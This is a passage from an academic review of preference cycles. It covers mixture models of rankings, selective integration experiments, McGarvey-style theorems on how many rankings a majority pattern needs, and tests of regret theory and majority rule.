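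The evidence from individuals is more damaging. Birnbaum compared each of the 18 Illinois students' answers in every pair of rounds. For 15 of them, the answers agreed less the further apart the rounds were, which would be very unlikely if each choice were a fresh draw from the same mixture (p = 0.004). In another experiment, a few people followed one ranking perfectly for at least two rounds and later followed exactly the opposite ranking for at least two more.

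These findings undermine the significance tests more than they undermine the limit of 2. If each answer follows some ranking and the researcher spreads the pairs evenly over the experiment, the expected sum can't exceed 2, whether the ranking changes with every question, changes once a week or drifts slowly. The adviser in the meeting-place story also kept the same ranking all day, so her answers to several questions on one day would not have been independent.

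Whole patterns of answers can reveal cycles that the choice probabilities leave in doubt. Participant 4 in Illinois did not significantly violate the mixture model, but gave the same circular set of answers about four gambles in 12 of the 20 rounds. If rankings are transitive and choices are independent, the probability of that pattern in a single round is at most (3/4)⁴, or about 32 percent, and the probability of seeing it at least 12 times is at most 0.8 percent. Birnbaum points out that there were five ways to pick four gambles from the set, so the result may have been luck.

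The two sides also disagree about errors. Regenwetter and colleagues find an error rate near 50 percent an unsatisfying explanation for a person who picks each option about half the time. Birnbaum objects that their mixture model allows no errors. He imagines someone choosing between an even chance of $95 or $12 and an even chance of $84 or $10, and switching 18 percent of the time, although the first gamble has the better prizes. The true-and-error model explains this by an error rate of 10 percent. Without errors, the switching would mean that the person sometimes prefers less money.

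### Rankings that take turns

Regenwetter and colleagues use the mixture model to deny that preferences are cyclic, but the model still gives one person several rankings. The person uses one ranking at a time instead of combining them by vote, so someone who thinks that agents contain several competing standards could accept either account. Only an account that explains apparent cycles as errors around a single ranking would leave the person with just one ranking.

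Most of the people in these experiments seem to have a single ranking. Birnbaum thinks the most common pattern among the Illinois students is a single ranking with errors. Among the students he tested with Gutierrez, the most common pattern was certainly a single ranking, by probability of winning.

Even when a chooser's ranking really changes, each ranking need not come from a separate criterion. Birnbaum gives an example with a single formula, which multiplies each prize by a weight based on its odds. As one parameter in that weight drifts from 0.7 to 0.4, the ranking of five gambles goes from safest first, through some intermediate orders, to riskiest first. The chooser produces at least four rankings while considering only prizes and odds.

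Choice probabilities usually don't reveal which rankings are in the mixture either. If all three probabilities are one half, the chooser might be alternating between the ranking A, B, C and its reverse, or drawing from all six rankings equally. The running example is an exception. Only three rankings contribute 2 to the cycle sum, so an error-free mixture with a sum of 2 can contain only those three. If each probability is 2/3, the chooser must use all three equally often.

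## The case for limited attention during the comparison

Someone comparing two flats may look at the size of both, then the light, then the noise. If they pay less attention to whichever flat is worse at each step, their choices across several such pairs can form a cycle, even if their scores for the flats never change and they care equally about all three criteria.

### How selective integration works

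Psychologists often model such decisions as sequential sampling. The chooser receives evidence about each option in pieces, called samples, and adds them up until they choose. For a flat, a sample might be its score on one criterion. A chooser who added every sample at full value would get the plain totals (62, 60 and 59 for the three flats) and would never choose in a cycle.

Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, propose that people instead use selective integration, which at each moment gives less weight to whichever option is then worse. It handles each pair of samples in three steps:

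1. The chooser perceives both samples, each with a random error called early noise.
2. The higher sample keeps its full value, and the chooser multiplies the lower one by a weight *w* between 0 and 1.
3. Each option's running total loses a fraction λ of its value (the leak), then gains the new sample and another random error, called late noise.

After the last pair, the chooser takes the option with the higher total. For option A, the third step is

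Y(t) = (1 − λ)Y(t − 1) + I(t) + late noise

where Y is A's running total and I(t) is its sample after the second step. Because of the leak, recent samples count for more than earlier ones. Early noise can make the worse sample look better, so that the chooser discounts the wrong one. Late noise affects only the totals.

Here is the comparison of flats A and B, without leak or noise:

| Criterion | A's score | B's score | Added to A | Added to B |
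|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 32 | 20 | 32 | 20*w* |
| Light | 10 | 30 | 10*w* | 30 |
| Quiet | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10*w* |
| Total | 62 | 60 | 52 + 10*w* | 30 + 30*w* |

A's lead over B is 22 − 20*w*, B's lead over C is 21 − 20*w*, and C's lead over A is 17 − 20*w*. When *w* = 1, the leads are 2, 1 and −3, so the ranking is A, B, C. When *w* is below 0.85, all three leads are positive and the chooser has the same cycle as under majority rule. This happens because the flat that is ahead on two criteria has only one of its scores discounted, while its rival has two.

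### Streams of bars

Tsetsos and colleagues ran four experiments with 93 people. In the first, 28 participants watched two streams of nine white bars, side by side, with a new pair every 400 milliseconds. The bars stood for two job candidates' scores on equally important dimensions, and participants had to pick the stream whose bars were taller on average. They could earn a bonus for accuracy.

Some trials had no right answer because the three streams contained the same nine bar heights. The experimenters ordered the heights so that A's bar was taller than B's in six of the nine pairs, B's was taller than C's in six, and C's was taller than A's in six. Participants chose A over B 61 percent of the time, B over C 63 percent and C over A 62 percent. Seventeen of the 28 participants significantly favoured the stream that had the taller bar in more pairs.

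In other trials, the experimenters added six pixels to every bar in one stream. Participants tended to choose the taller stream even when it won only three of the nine pairs, so they can't have been just counting wins. But they did better when the taller stream also won more pairs.

Selective integration also predicts a bias towards the more variable option, which a vote does not. Suppose one option has samples of 20 and 10, and its rival has 15 and 15. Each wins once, by the same margin, so a vote and a plain sum both end in a tie. Selective integration gives the first option 20 + 10*w* and the second 15 + 15*w*, so it favours the first whenever *w* is below 1. The participants showed this bias. They were 23 percentage points more accurate when the taller stream was the more variable one than when it was the steadier one.

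People don't seem to discount the worse sample only because the bars go by too fast. A second experiment, with 17 people, slowed the bars to one pair per second and found a similar preference for frequent winners. In a third, with 27 people, the preference was stronger with twelve pairs of bars than with six. If people were using a shortcut to make up for scarce information, they should have relied on it less with twelve pairs.

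The first experiment could not establish that any one person had a stable cycle, because participants saw each comparison only once and each new comparison used different heights. For the fourth, the experimenters gave each of 21 people one fixed set of three candidates, with scores for intelligence, motivation and experience. Nineteen of them compared each pair 162 times, and the other two, because of a technical error, 81 times. Eleven significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, ten of them in the predicted direction. These six give an idea of the range:

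| Participant | A over B | B over C | C over A | Cycle sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 80% | 81% | 82% | 2.43 |
| 21 | 81% | 69% | 83% | 2.33 |
| 10 | 67% | 80% | 67% | 2.14 |
| 5 | 70% | 69% | 69% | 2.08 |
| 1 | 65% | 62% | 58% | 1.85 |
| 17 | 36% | 36% | 40% | 1.12 |

Participant 17 had the reverse cycle, which selective integration does not predict. Tsetsos and colleagues suggest that this person responded to large differences and overlooked small ones.

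These are among the best data on individual preference cycles. But the three candidates had equal totals, so nobody lost anything by choosing in a cycle, and the experimenters gave no feedback on these trials. A very slight bias can decide a choice between exactly tied options.

Tsetsos and colleagues also fitted competing models to each person's choices. In all four experiments, the version of selective integration that fitted the most people best had late noise but no early noise. They compared it with versions of majority rule only in the first experiment. Majority rule was not the best fit for any participant there, even when it could ignore small differences. The estimates of *w* were roughly between 0.7 and 1, so most people discounted the worse bar only mildly.

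### Why discarding information might help

Ignoring part of the evidence sounds like a mistake, and without late noise it is one. Tsetsos and colleagues simulated choosers who compared twelve pairs of samples. The better option's samples averaged 100 and the worse option's 95, both with a standard deviation of 10. These settings give roughly the following accuracies, where high late noise means an error with a standard deviation of 15 on each running total at every step:

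| Weight on the worse sample | No late noise | High late noise |
|---|---|---|
| *w* = 1 | 89% | 75% |
| *w* = 0.5 | 86% | 84% |

Halving the lower sample increases the average gap between the two options from 5 to about 17 per step. The gap also varies more, because the worse option sometimes has the higher sample, which explains the small loss of accuracy without late noise. But late noise stays the same size, so it is less likely to reverse the larger gap. In the simulations, the best value of *w* fell as late noise rose. More early noise raised it towards 1, because the higher sample was then less likely to belong to the better option.

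If people discount the worse sample to protect themselves against late noise, people with more late noise should discount it more. Tsetsos and colleagues found this in all four experiments, with correlations from 0.52 to 0.81 between a person's estimated late noise and the strength of the discounting. They found no correlation when they fitted the model to artificial choosers whose late noise and *w* were unrelated, so the fitting method probably didn't create the correlation in the human data.

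This is good evidence that the two go together, but not that people lower *w* because their totals are noisy. Nobody altered a participant's late noise to see whether *w* changed. The argument also assumes that a chooser can't amplify both samples. Tsetsos and colleagues accept that a strong enough boost to both might work better than discounting one, but think that limits on the brain's energy and computing capacity rule it out. The benefit also depends on the samples being large compared with the differences between them. Halving a 95 that stands beside a 100 widens the gap from 5 to more than 50. If the same samples were measured from 95, so that they averaged 5 and 0, discounting would bring no such benefit.

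### The objection about pooled trials

Davis-Stober, Park, Brown and Regenwetter objected in a 2016 letter, *Reported violations of rationality may be aggregation artifacts*, that the violations came from pooling different types of trial. They argued that a model that values each option independently of the other might explain the data.

In the fourth experiment, the three dimensions appeared in random order. If a chooser's totals leaked so much that only the last sample counted, the chooser would rank the candidates by whichever dimension appeared last. Pooling the trials could then produce an apparent cycle even with a *w* of 1, as it did with the adviser's meeting places.

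Tsetsos and colleagues had already considered this possibility in the original paper, because participants did give later bars more weight. They simulated each person using that person's estimated leak and noise but no discounting, and the predicted choices were close to 50 percent. For the two people whose predictions were furthest from 50 percent, 3.2 percent and 0.15 percent of the simulated sessions significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, no more than chance would produce. In *Reply to Davis-Stober et al*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) called the letter's analysis misleading and presented further evidence for their original findings.

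The simulations make leak an unlikely explanation, but they don't cover every way a person's ranking might change between trials. For instance, someone might judge each trial by whichever pair of bars caught their eye. Regenwetter and colleagues argue that only a stricter test, a cycle sum above 2, can exclude all such mixtures of rankings. Five of the 21 participants were above 2, three of them significantly. Two of those three had p-values below 0.001, which would happen by chance in at most about one such experiment in 4,800. At least two people therefore almost certainly had cycles that no error-free mixture of rankings can explain. For most of the others, the data fit either account. Tsetsos and colleagues reply that the strict test misses genuine cycles when choices are noisy. That is true, but it doesn't show that these other participants had genuine cycles.

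*Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments that avoid the problem with presentation order by showing each choice on a single display. It still found violations of transitivity using the stricter statistical method, and one of the experiments was a preregistered replication. People also differed a great deal. *Violations of choice transitivity depend on "within-attribute" vs. "within-alternative" processes*, apparently an earlier account of the same experiments, reports that violations were more common when the display grouped the information by attribute than when it grouped the same information by option. A drifting ranking doesn't easily explain this difference, unless the layout also affects the drift. The difference fits selective integration, but it also fits majority rule and any other method that compares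 options one attribute at a time.

### Trouble for a single weight

In the model, the preference for frequent winners and the preference for variable options both come from *w*, so people who show one strongly should tend to show the other. Tsetsos (2017), in *The Dynamics of Selective Integration during Rapid Experiential Decisions*, tested this in data from all 93 participants and found a correlation of zero between the two preferences. The model also predicted a much weaker preference for variable options than participants showed.

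He found the same two problems in a new experiment, in which 25 people compared streams of two-digit numbers. He then let the two samples in each pair suppress each other, so that the discount depended on their sizes. In the original model, a 60 suppresses a 59 as much as a 49. In the version that fitted best, how strongly a sample suppressed the other also depended on how high it was. This version was the best model for 48 percent of participants, compared with 28 percent for the original.

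Mezzadri and Woodford tested the basic idea more directly in *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons* (2026). They showed 112 people two sequences of seven numbers and asked them either to keep the sequence with the higher average or to discard the one with the lower average. They paired the same numbers in different ways, which should make no difference to someone who evaluates each sequence separately. But accuracy was 74 percent when the paired numbers were close together and only 52 to 53 percent when they were further apart, so people must have been comparing the numbers pair by pair.

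Selective integration was nevertheless a poor explanation, and was not the best model for any participant. For more than half, the best model was an additive-difference model that raises the size of each difference to a power β, keeps its sign, and adds up the results. This gives a plain sum when β is 1 and majority rule when β is 0. Models in which large differences made the comparison noisier without biasing it were better for others. When Mezzadri and Woodford combined the two ideas, the combined model fitted most participants best.

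The fitted values of β suggest that people differ in kind. In one group of 52 people, everyone had a β between 0 and 1, and some had a β close to 0, as if they were counting wins. In the other group, of 54, β was typically 1 or higher. The experiment did not test for cycles, but someone with a β below about 0.8 would cycle through the three flats in the majority direction, and someone with a β above about 1.2 would cycle in reverse.

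Mezzadri and Woodford's case against selective integration may be weaker than it looks. Before fitting the models, they rescaled the numbers to lie between −1 and 1. Shifting every number by the same amount doesn't affect a model based on differences, but it does affect selective integration, because discounting a negative number raises it. If two samples are −0.4 and −0.6, a *w* of 0.5 turns the −0.6 into −0.3, so the worse sample becomes the better one. A fair comparison would also fit selective integration to the original numbers.

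### Rescaling each comparison

Other models produce cycles by normalising, or rescaling, the scores on each criterion before adding them up. One kind divides each score by the sum of the two options' scores on that criterion, so a lead of 20 over 10 counts for more than a lead of 120 over 110. Similarly, people notice a ten-gram difference between letters but not between suitcases. Landry and Webb (2021) base a general theory of choice, called pairwise normalisation, on comparisons of this sort.

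Dividing by the sum puts A ahead of B by 0.064 and B ahead of C by 0.046, but C is behind A by 0.007, so the preferences don't quite form a cycle. If C scored 30 for quiet instead of 29, it would beat A and still lose to B, which would complete the cycle.

Another kind, range normalisation, divides each score by the gap between the highest and lowest scores on that criterion. With only two options, that gap is the difference between their scores, so every lead becomes exactly 1 and adding up the leads gives majority rule. A system that only adjusts its sensitivity can therefore make the same choices as a majority vote among its criteria.

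Tsetsos and colleagues reject both dividing by the sum and dividing by the range as explanations of their results, because neither predicts the preference they found for variable options. If one option's samples are 20 and 10 and the other's are 15 and 15, dividing by the sum favours the steadier option and dividing by the range gives a tie.

### How close this comes to a vote

Selective integration can look like a vote because the number of wins affects the result. Suppose *a* is the higher of two scores on a criterion and *b* the lower. After discounting, the lead is *a* − *wb*, which can be split into two parts:

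*a* − *wb* = ½(1 + *w*)(*a* − *b*) + ½(1 − *w*)(*a* + *b*)

The first part is an ordinary difference and cannot produce a cycle by itself. The second part is like a vote for the winner, except that its size depends on how high the two scores are. When scores are high and close together, these votes are nearly equal and can outweigh the differences even if *w* is only slightly below 1. Adding 100 points to every score for the flats raises the threshold for a cycle from 0.85 to 0.975. This helps explain why such mild discounting affected choices between bars of around 100 pixels.

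However, lowering *w* to 0 doesn't turn selective integration into majority rule. An option with scores of 60, 10 and 10 would then beat one with scores of 20, 20 and 20, by 60 to 40, even though it loses on two of the three criteria.

The two accounts also make different predictions when a third option is added. In an example from Tsetsos and colleagues, Bali scores 35 for weather and 15 for expense, and Berlin scores 10 and 30. If the chooser ignores the lower score on each criterion, Bali wins by 35 to 30. If Dresden is added, with scores of 5 and 25, and the chooser ignores only the lowest of the three scores on each criterion, Berlin keeps both its scores while Bali loses its 15, so Berlin wins by 40 to 35. If each criterion counted as one vote, Bali and Berlin would tie with or without Dresden. The worm study described earlier, *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric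 modulatory effects within single sensory neurons*, suggests that similar interference between options may underlie both cycles and this kind of reversal.

Selective integration can therefore be a way of combining several criteria, if each sample is a score on a different one. But the samples can equally be repeated readings of one quantity, like the heights of the bars, and a cycle doesn't show which they are. The process can also produce a cycle with only two samples per option, even when a vote would tie on every pair. For example, if A scores 21 and 1, B scores 20 and 10, and C scores 1 and 22, then with a *w* of 0.5, A beats B by 21.5 to 20, B beats C by 25 to 22.5, and C beats A by 22.5 to 21.5.

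## Whether cycles reveal how many criteria there are

A majority vote among three criteria puts the three flats in a cycle, but a cycle does not show that an agent has three criteria. Even an observer who knew that the agent decides by a vote among its criteria could work out only the smallest number of criteria that would produce the same choices.

### McGarvey's construction

In *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, McGarvey (1953) proved that for any choice of a winner from each pair of options, some set of ordinary rankings produces the same winners by majority vote.

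Miller sets out the proof, which constructs the rankings pair by pair. To make x beat y, we add two rankings. One starts with x and y and continues with all the other options in some order. The other starts with those other options in reverse order and ends with x and y. Both rankings put x above y, but they disagree on every other pair, so those votes cancel. If we do this for every pair, each chosen winner wins by exactly two votes. With *n* options, this takes *n*(*n* − 1) rankings.

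For a cycle among three options, the recipe gives six:

| To produce | One ranking | Its partner |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | A, B, C | C, A, B |
| B over C | B, C, A | A, B, C |
| C over A | C, A, B | B, C, A |

These are Condorcet's three rankings, each appearing twice. All three choices win by four votes to two, and would still win by two to one without the duplicates. Two rankings would not be enough, because an option could then win only if both rankings preferred it, and choices that all agree with one ranking can't form a cycle.

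### How few rankings are enough

McGarvey's recipe uses more rankings than necessary because each couple of rankings settles only one pair of options, when a couple can often settle several. For example, the rankings A, B, C, D and B, A, D, C both put A and B above C and D, which settles four pairs, and they cancel out on the other two. *On the Representation of Directed Graphs as Unions of Orderings* (Erdös and Moser, 1964) uses couples like this to show that the number of rankings needed grows no faster than *n*/log *n*.

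Richard Stearns had already shown in 1959 that *n* + 2 rankings (*n* + 1 if *n* is odd) are always enough to produce any pattern of pairwise wins among *n* options, and that some patterns require a number of rankings that grows at least as fast as *n*/log *n*. The lower limit comes from comparing the number of patterns with the number of ways to fill in the rankings. Among 19 options, for example, there are about 3 × 10⁵¹ patterns but only about 3 × 10⁵⁰ sets of three rankings, so three rankings can't produce them all.

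Fiol (2012), in *A Note on the Voting Problem*, points out that Erdös and Moser's proof, unlike those of McGarvey and Stearns, doesn't give an explicit set of rankings. He improves on Stearns with a step-by-step method that needs *n* + 1 rankings minus the whole-number part of log₂ *n*. For small sets of options, the exact answer is much lower than any of these formulas suggests:

| Options | McGarvey | Stearns | Fiol | Needed for the hardest pattern |
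|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 20 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 42 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 56 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 12 | 132 | 14 | 10 | 5 |

The smallest number of rankings that can produce a given set of preferences by majority vote is always odd if there are no ties. With an even number of rankings, the winner of each pairwise comparison is at least two votes ahead, so we could drop any one ranking without changing the result.

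Three rankings can produce every pattern on up to seven options. Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*, confirmed by computer that on eight options, 96 of the 6,880 patterns need more than three (counting patterns that differ only in the options' names as one). In a vote among three, the winner of each pair has the support of at least two thirds of the voters. But in each of these 96 patterns, at least one winner has 65 percent or less, however many voters there are, so three rankings can't produce them.

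The corresponding limit for five rankings is still unknown. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, checked that five rankings can produce every pattern on up to 12 options and found patterns on 22 options that five rankings can't produce. The smallest pattern that needs more than five rankings therefore has between 13 and 22 options.

Finding the smallest number of rankings that produce a given pattern can be very hard. In *Recognizing k-inducible Digraphs is NP-complete*, Brandt and Frank (2026) settled a long-standing question by proving that it is NP-complete to decide whether three rankings are enough. Anyone can quickly check three proposed rankings, but a method that always quickly determined whether such rankings exist would also make it possible to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. They convert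 a type of logical puzzle into a pattern that three rankings can produce exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The problem is also NP-complete for any fixed number of rankings above three.

This matters little for psychology experiments, which use few options. Bachmeier and colleagues' program took an average of 12.5 seconds to test whether three rankings could produce a random pattern on 100 options. Some smaller patterns are much harder. The program ran for six weeks without deciding whether five rankings could produce one pattern on 23 options in which every option beats exactly eleven others. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan's search showed in 22 hours on a laptop that five rankings can't produce it.

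### Why the smallest number is not the actual number

An agent can always have more criteria than its choices require. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments determined by three and five voters*, note that adding any ranking and its reverse leaves every margin unchanged. Suppose the agent choosing a flat also had one criterion that favoured older buildings and another that favoured newer ones. The two would cancel in every comparison, so the agent would have five criteria but the same cycle.

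In elections, the number of voters needed to explain a majority pattern can be far smaller than the number who voted. Bachmeier and colleagues examined PrefLib, a public library of preference data whose data sets each come from between 4 and 44,000 voters. It contained 354 majority patterns without ties. Of these, 294 were ordinary rankings, which a single voter could have produced, so they show only that the electorate had at least one member. Three voters could have produced another 58. One pattern needed five voters, and the program couldn't determine the number for the last one within a day.

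In experiments, the bound hardly varies. With Tversky's five gambles, it is three if the choices contain a cycle and one if they don't. With nine options, it is at most five. Rose's list of 13 crimes is just long enough that a pattern might need more than five rankings, but nobody knows whether any pattern on 13 options does.

The bound also assumes that all criteria have equal weight. A criterion that counts double has the same effect as two identical rankings, so four criteria might produce a pattern that would require five if their weights were equal.

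A more serious problem is that the bound assumes the criteria are combined by majority vote. Tversky's gambles differed only in prize and odds, yet an observer who interpreted a participant's cycle as the result of a majority vote would have to conclude that the participant had at least three criteria. A threshold rule can produce the same cycle with only two criteria, and regret can produce it with only one.

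### A hypothesis that fits every pattern

McGarvey's theorem is also a problem for testing whether an agent chooses by majority vote among its criteria. Five options allow 1,024 patterns of pairwise wins. Only 120 of them fit a single ranking, so choices that do are some evidence that the agent uses one. A vote among three unspecified criteria can produce all 1,024, so no pattern of choices could count against it.

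Naming the criteria in advance makes the hypothesis testable. Three specified rankings of five options produce only one of the 1,024 possible patterns of pairwise preference. May's experiment was informative because his three headings predicted the direction of the cycles. If he had allowed the students any three criteria, he could have explained the opposite cycle just as easily by reversing all three rankings.

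An observer who doesn't know all the criteria can still test for majority voting if they are sure that one option is better than another on every criterion. Suppose x ranks above y on every criterion, and y beats z. Miller points out that the majority of criteria that place y above z must then also place x above z. For example, if flat A is better in every respect than a shabbier copy of itself, A must beat every flat that the copy beats. An agent that repeatedly violated this rule would not be choosing by majority vote. But passing the test would be weak evidence of a vote, because a weighted sum and most other sensible rules would pass it too.

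The voters don't even need to have rankings. The mathematician Gil Kalai asked how far McGarvey's theorem would hold for other kinds of voters, including voters whose own preferences are cyclic. *What majority decisions are possible* considers any family of voters that stays the same when the options swap names. Majorities of such voters can produce every pattern unless, for every voter in the family, each option wins exactly half its comparisons. So an observer who accepts a vote as the explanation still can't infer that each voter is consistent.

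### Different rankings for different menus

Economists have also counted the rankings an agent would need if it used them one at a time. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, consider someone who chooses one option from every possible menu, from pairs up to the full set. They look for the smallest set of rankings such that at least one ranking places each chosen option first on its menu.

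In one example, a diner chooses chicken from a menu of only steak and chicken, but steak when the menu also has frog's legs. No single ranking fits both choices, but two rankings do, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. Using two rankings is plausible because the diner may infer something about the quality of the kitchen from seeing frog's legs on the menu.

With *N* options, *N* − 1 rankings are always enough to explain the agent's choices. Let b be an option that the agent does not choose from the full menu. For every other option, we write a ranking with that option first and b second. When the agent chooses something other than b, the ranking with that option first explains the choice. When it chooses b, some option must be missing from the menu, and the missing option's ranking explains the choice because it puts b ahead of everything that remains.

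Kalai and colleagues also prove that, as the number of options *N* grows, the share of possible choice patterns that need fewer than *N* − 1 rankings shrinks to zero. So when there are many options, most patterns need almost as many rankings as there are options. Kalai and colleagues consider an explanation less meaningful the more rankings it needs.

The smallest number of rankings that explains an agent's choices need not match the agent's actual method either. The number can be too high. Suppose someone always takes the second-largest slice of cake, so as not to look greedy. They have one ranking by size and a simple habit, but Kalai and colleagues prove that explaining their choices from *N* slices takes log₂ *N* rankings, rounded up, which is four for 16 slices. The number can also be too low. Someone might take the largest flat on offer if it has more than 50 square metres, and otherwise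 the quietest. They use two criteria, but one ranking explains all their choices: first the flats above 50 square metres in order of size, then the rest in order of quiet.

If every menu is a pair, this kind of count gives almost no information about the number of criteria. Any ranking and its reverse can explain any pattern of choices, because one of them always favours the chosen option. For example, the ranking A, B, C accounts for A over B and B over C, and its reverse accounts for C over A. This cycle therefore requires three rankings if the agent chooses by a vote among them, but only two if it uses one ranking at a time.

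Other models let the agent combine its criteria differently for each menu. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* studies agents with several scores for each option and counts how often their choices depart from those of a rational chooser. If rescaling the scores doesn't change the choices, then apart from special cases, reproducing the agent's behaviour takes at most five scores per departure. A model with enough scores can therefore fit even very erratic behaviour.

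### What else an observer would need to know

Repeating the pairwise choices doesn't reveal the number of rankings either, because using the ranking A, B, C and its reverse equally often gives the same choice probabilities as using all six rankings equally often. A mixture of six rankings has five free proportions, but three pairs provide only three choice probabilities. Five options have 120 possible rankings, which gives 119 free proportions and only ten choice probabilities. If some mixture fits those ten probabilities, then a mixture of at most 11 rankings fits them too. A mixture of all 120 also fits them, unless the probabilities lie exactly on the boundary of what mixtures can produce. The same problem arises when trying to count the rankings behind a language model's choices.

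Larger menus help. When all three options are available, an agent that alternates between A, B, C and C, B, A never takes B, while an agent that uses all six rankings equally takes B a third of the time. But with four or more options, even a complete record of choices from every menu may not be enough:

| Agent | Rankings, used equally often |
|---|---|
| Ann | A, B, C, D and B, A, D, C |
| Ben | A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D |
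| Cat | All four of these |

All three agents choose A half the time whenever A and B are both available. If only one of those two is available, they always choose it, and if neither is available, they choose C and D equally often. Their choices therefore cannot show whether an agent has two rankings or four, whatever the menu.

Asking for a full ranking each time, or asking two questions before the agent can switch rankings, would distinguish Ann, Ben and Cat immediately. When they prefer A to B, Ann always prefers C to D, Ben always prefers D to C, and Cat does each half the time. But the observer has to allow for errors. If someone with a single ranking of five options errs on 10 percent of pairs, only about 35 percent of complete passes through the ten pairs will be free of errors, so counting every distinct set of answers as a new ranking would greatly overstate the number of rankings.

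These methods work for agents that use one ranking at a time. A voting agent would give the same cyclic answers in every state, so an observer would have to change the options instead. Suppose the observer knows five attributes of two flats, and one flat leads on all five. The observer then gives the other flat the lead on one attribute at a time. If all five attributes have an equal vote, the agent's choice switches at the third change. If only space, light and quiet have a vote, it switches as soon as the other flat leads on two of those, and changes to the other two attributes have no effect. By making the changes in different orders, the observer can find out which attributes have a vote and whether any counts for more than the others.

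Even this counts the attributes in the observer's description, which might not match the agent's criteria. For instance, the agent might combine space and light into a single judgement of comfort. The observer could detect this by varying how far one option leads on each attribute, as well as which option leads. If the agent combines the two, a large enough lead on space will make up for a deficit on light, which could never happen if the agent counted them as separate votes.

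## Experiments that set the explanations against each other

Almost any circular set of choices fits several explanations, so experimenters look for options where the explanations predict different choices. They can check which way the cycle runs, since regret theory and majority rule across equally likely states predict opposite directions. They can ask the same person the same questions again, because random errors seldom produce the same cycle twice. They can also check whether the cycle depends on a choice between nearly equal options, where noise is most likely to affect the result.

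Random errors can make one preference cycle more common than its reverse even when people's true preferences are not cyclic. If people with the ranking A, B, C err on 20 percent of choices, they produce the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A four times as often as its reverse, because the first takes one error and the reverse takes two. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, criticises earlier research for treating such an imbalance as evidence of cyclic preferences. Equal frequencies would not rule out cyclic preferences, since a person may truly have one cycle on some days and its reverse on others.

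### Rearranging the prizes

In 2015 Michael Birnbaum and Enrico Diecidue tested majority rule and regret theory together. Both theories compare two bets state by state, so they share some predictions. Three bets on the colour of a marble show how this works. The colours are equally likely, and each bet's prizes are for red, white and blue in that order:

| Bet | First arrangement | Second arrangement |
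|---|---|---|
| A | $4, $5, $6 | $6, $4, $5 |
| B | $5, $7, $3 | $5, $7, $3 |
| C | $9, $1, $5 | $1, $5, $9 |

In the first arrangement, majority rule favours B over A, C over B and A over C. In the second, it favours A over B, B over C and C over A. A regretful chooser who squares the differences in dollars has the opposite cycle each time. Under both theories, rearranging the prizes therefore reverses the cycle. Birnbaum and Diecidue call this reversal recycling. Someone who values each bet by its own prizes and odds should make the same choices in both arrangements, because each bet offers the same three prizes at the same odds.

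Both theories also predict that choices satisfy a condition called restricted branch independence. If two bets pay the same amount on blue, then blue contributes nothing to a state-by-state comparison, so raising that shared prize from $2 to $50 should leave the choice unchanged. Birnbaum had been reporting violations of this condition since the 1990s, and they count against both theories regardless of the direction of any cycles.

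The cycles themselves mostly did not appear. *Risky decision making* reports that one of the 2015 experiments used bets for which a general model covering both theories implies that people must violate transitivity, but the violations did not occur. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008) had already tested regret theory by repeating each choice, and found that very few people repeated a circular pattern. Both of these designs, and the bets that Baillon and colleagues tailored to each student, should have produced regret cycles but produced few or none.

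### When the likelier winner runs in a circle

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, had more success. They built their gambles around the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox, in which A is likely to beat B, B is likely to beat C, and C is likely to beat A. One of their 11 sets looked like this, with three equally likely prizes in each gamble:

| Gamble | Prizes | Average |
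|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

If the gambles are played separately, X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. A person who always chose the gamble more likely to pay more would be applying majority rule to the possible outcomes, and would choose in a cycle.

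One hundred people answered every pair twice. Some chose in the predicted cycle, but more chose in the opposite one. Birnbaum (2020) reanalysed the data with the true-and-error model, which uses repeated answers to separate errors from real preferences. He estimated that 11 percent of the preference patterns were cycles favouring the option more likely to win and about 18 percent were cycles in the opposite direction, with significant evidence of cycles in four of the 11 sets. Butler (2020) replied in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors* that these results generally supported the original paper, which had taken no position on the direction of the cycles.

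That is a fair defence of the claim that cycles exist, but not of majority rule, which predicts cycles in only one direction. The opposite cycles look like regret, but the gambles are a poor test of regret theory because it is compatible with either those cycles or a consistent ranking. If the chooser squares the differences in pleasure colour by colour, the theory gives the ranking Z, X, Y for the set above when pleasure rises in line with the prize, and the opposite cycle when pleasure rises with the square root of the prize.

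Birnbaum then gave the four sets with the clearest cycles to 22 people, who answered each question 60 times over 30 sessions. Seven of the 22 showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. Only one of them followed the likelier winner. For 21 of the 22, answers differed more the further apart the sessions were, and 14 participants changed their true preferences during the study, so even recurring cycles were not always permanent.

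In a later experiment, 260 undergraduates chose among the same four sets in two blocks of trials. The main analysis excluded 40 who answered too inconsistently. Among the other 220, only about 3 percent of preference patterns were cyclic, with 1 percent in the direction produced by choosing the likelier winner and 2 percent in the opposite direction. Earlier estimates for these four sets were 44 percent in Butler and Pogrebna's data and 14 percent in Birnbaum's study of individuals.

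Selection explains part of this fall, because these four sets had produced the most cycles the first time, partly by luck. The statistical method doesn't explain it, since all three estimates come from versions of the true-and-error model, and allowing two error rates for each question instead of one made almost no difference to the last estimate. The rest may come from who took part and how long they spent on the task. Thirty sessions of similar gambles give people plenty of time to settle on a shortcut, though the undergraduates seem to have found one in two blocks. On a quarter of occasions they took a sure $8 over a bet that paid $8, $9 or $10, as if they had learned to look for the safe option without comparing the prizes.

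### Thresholds or trade-offs

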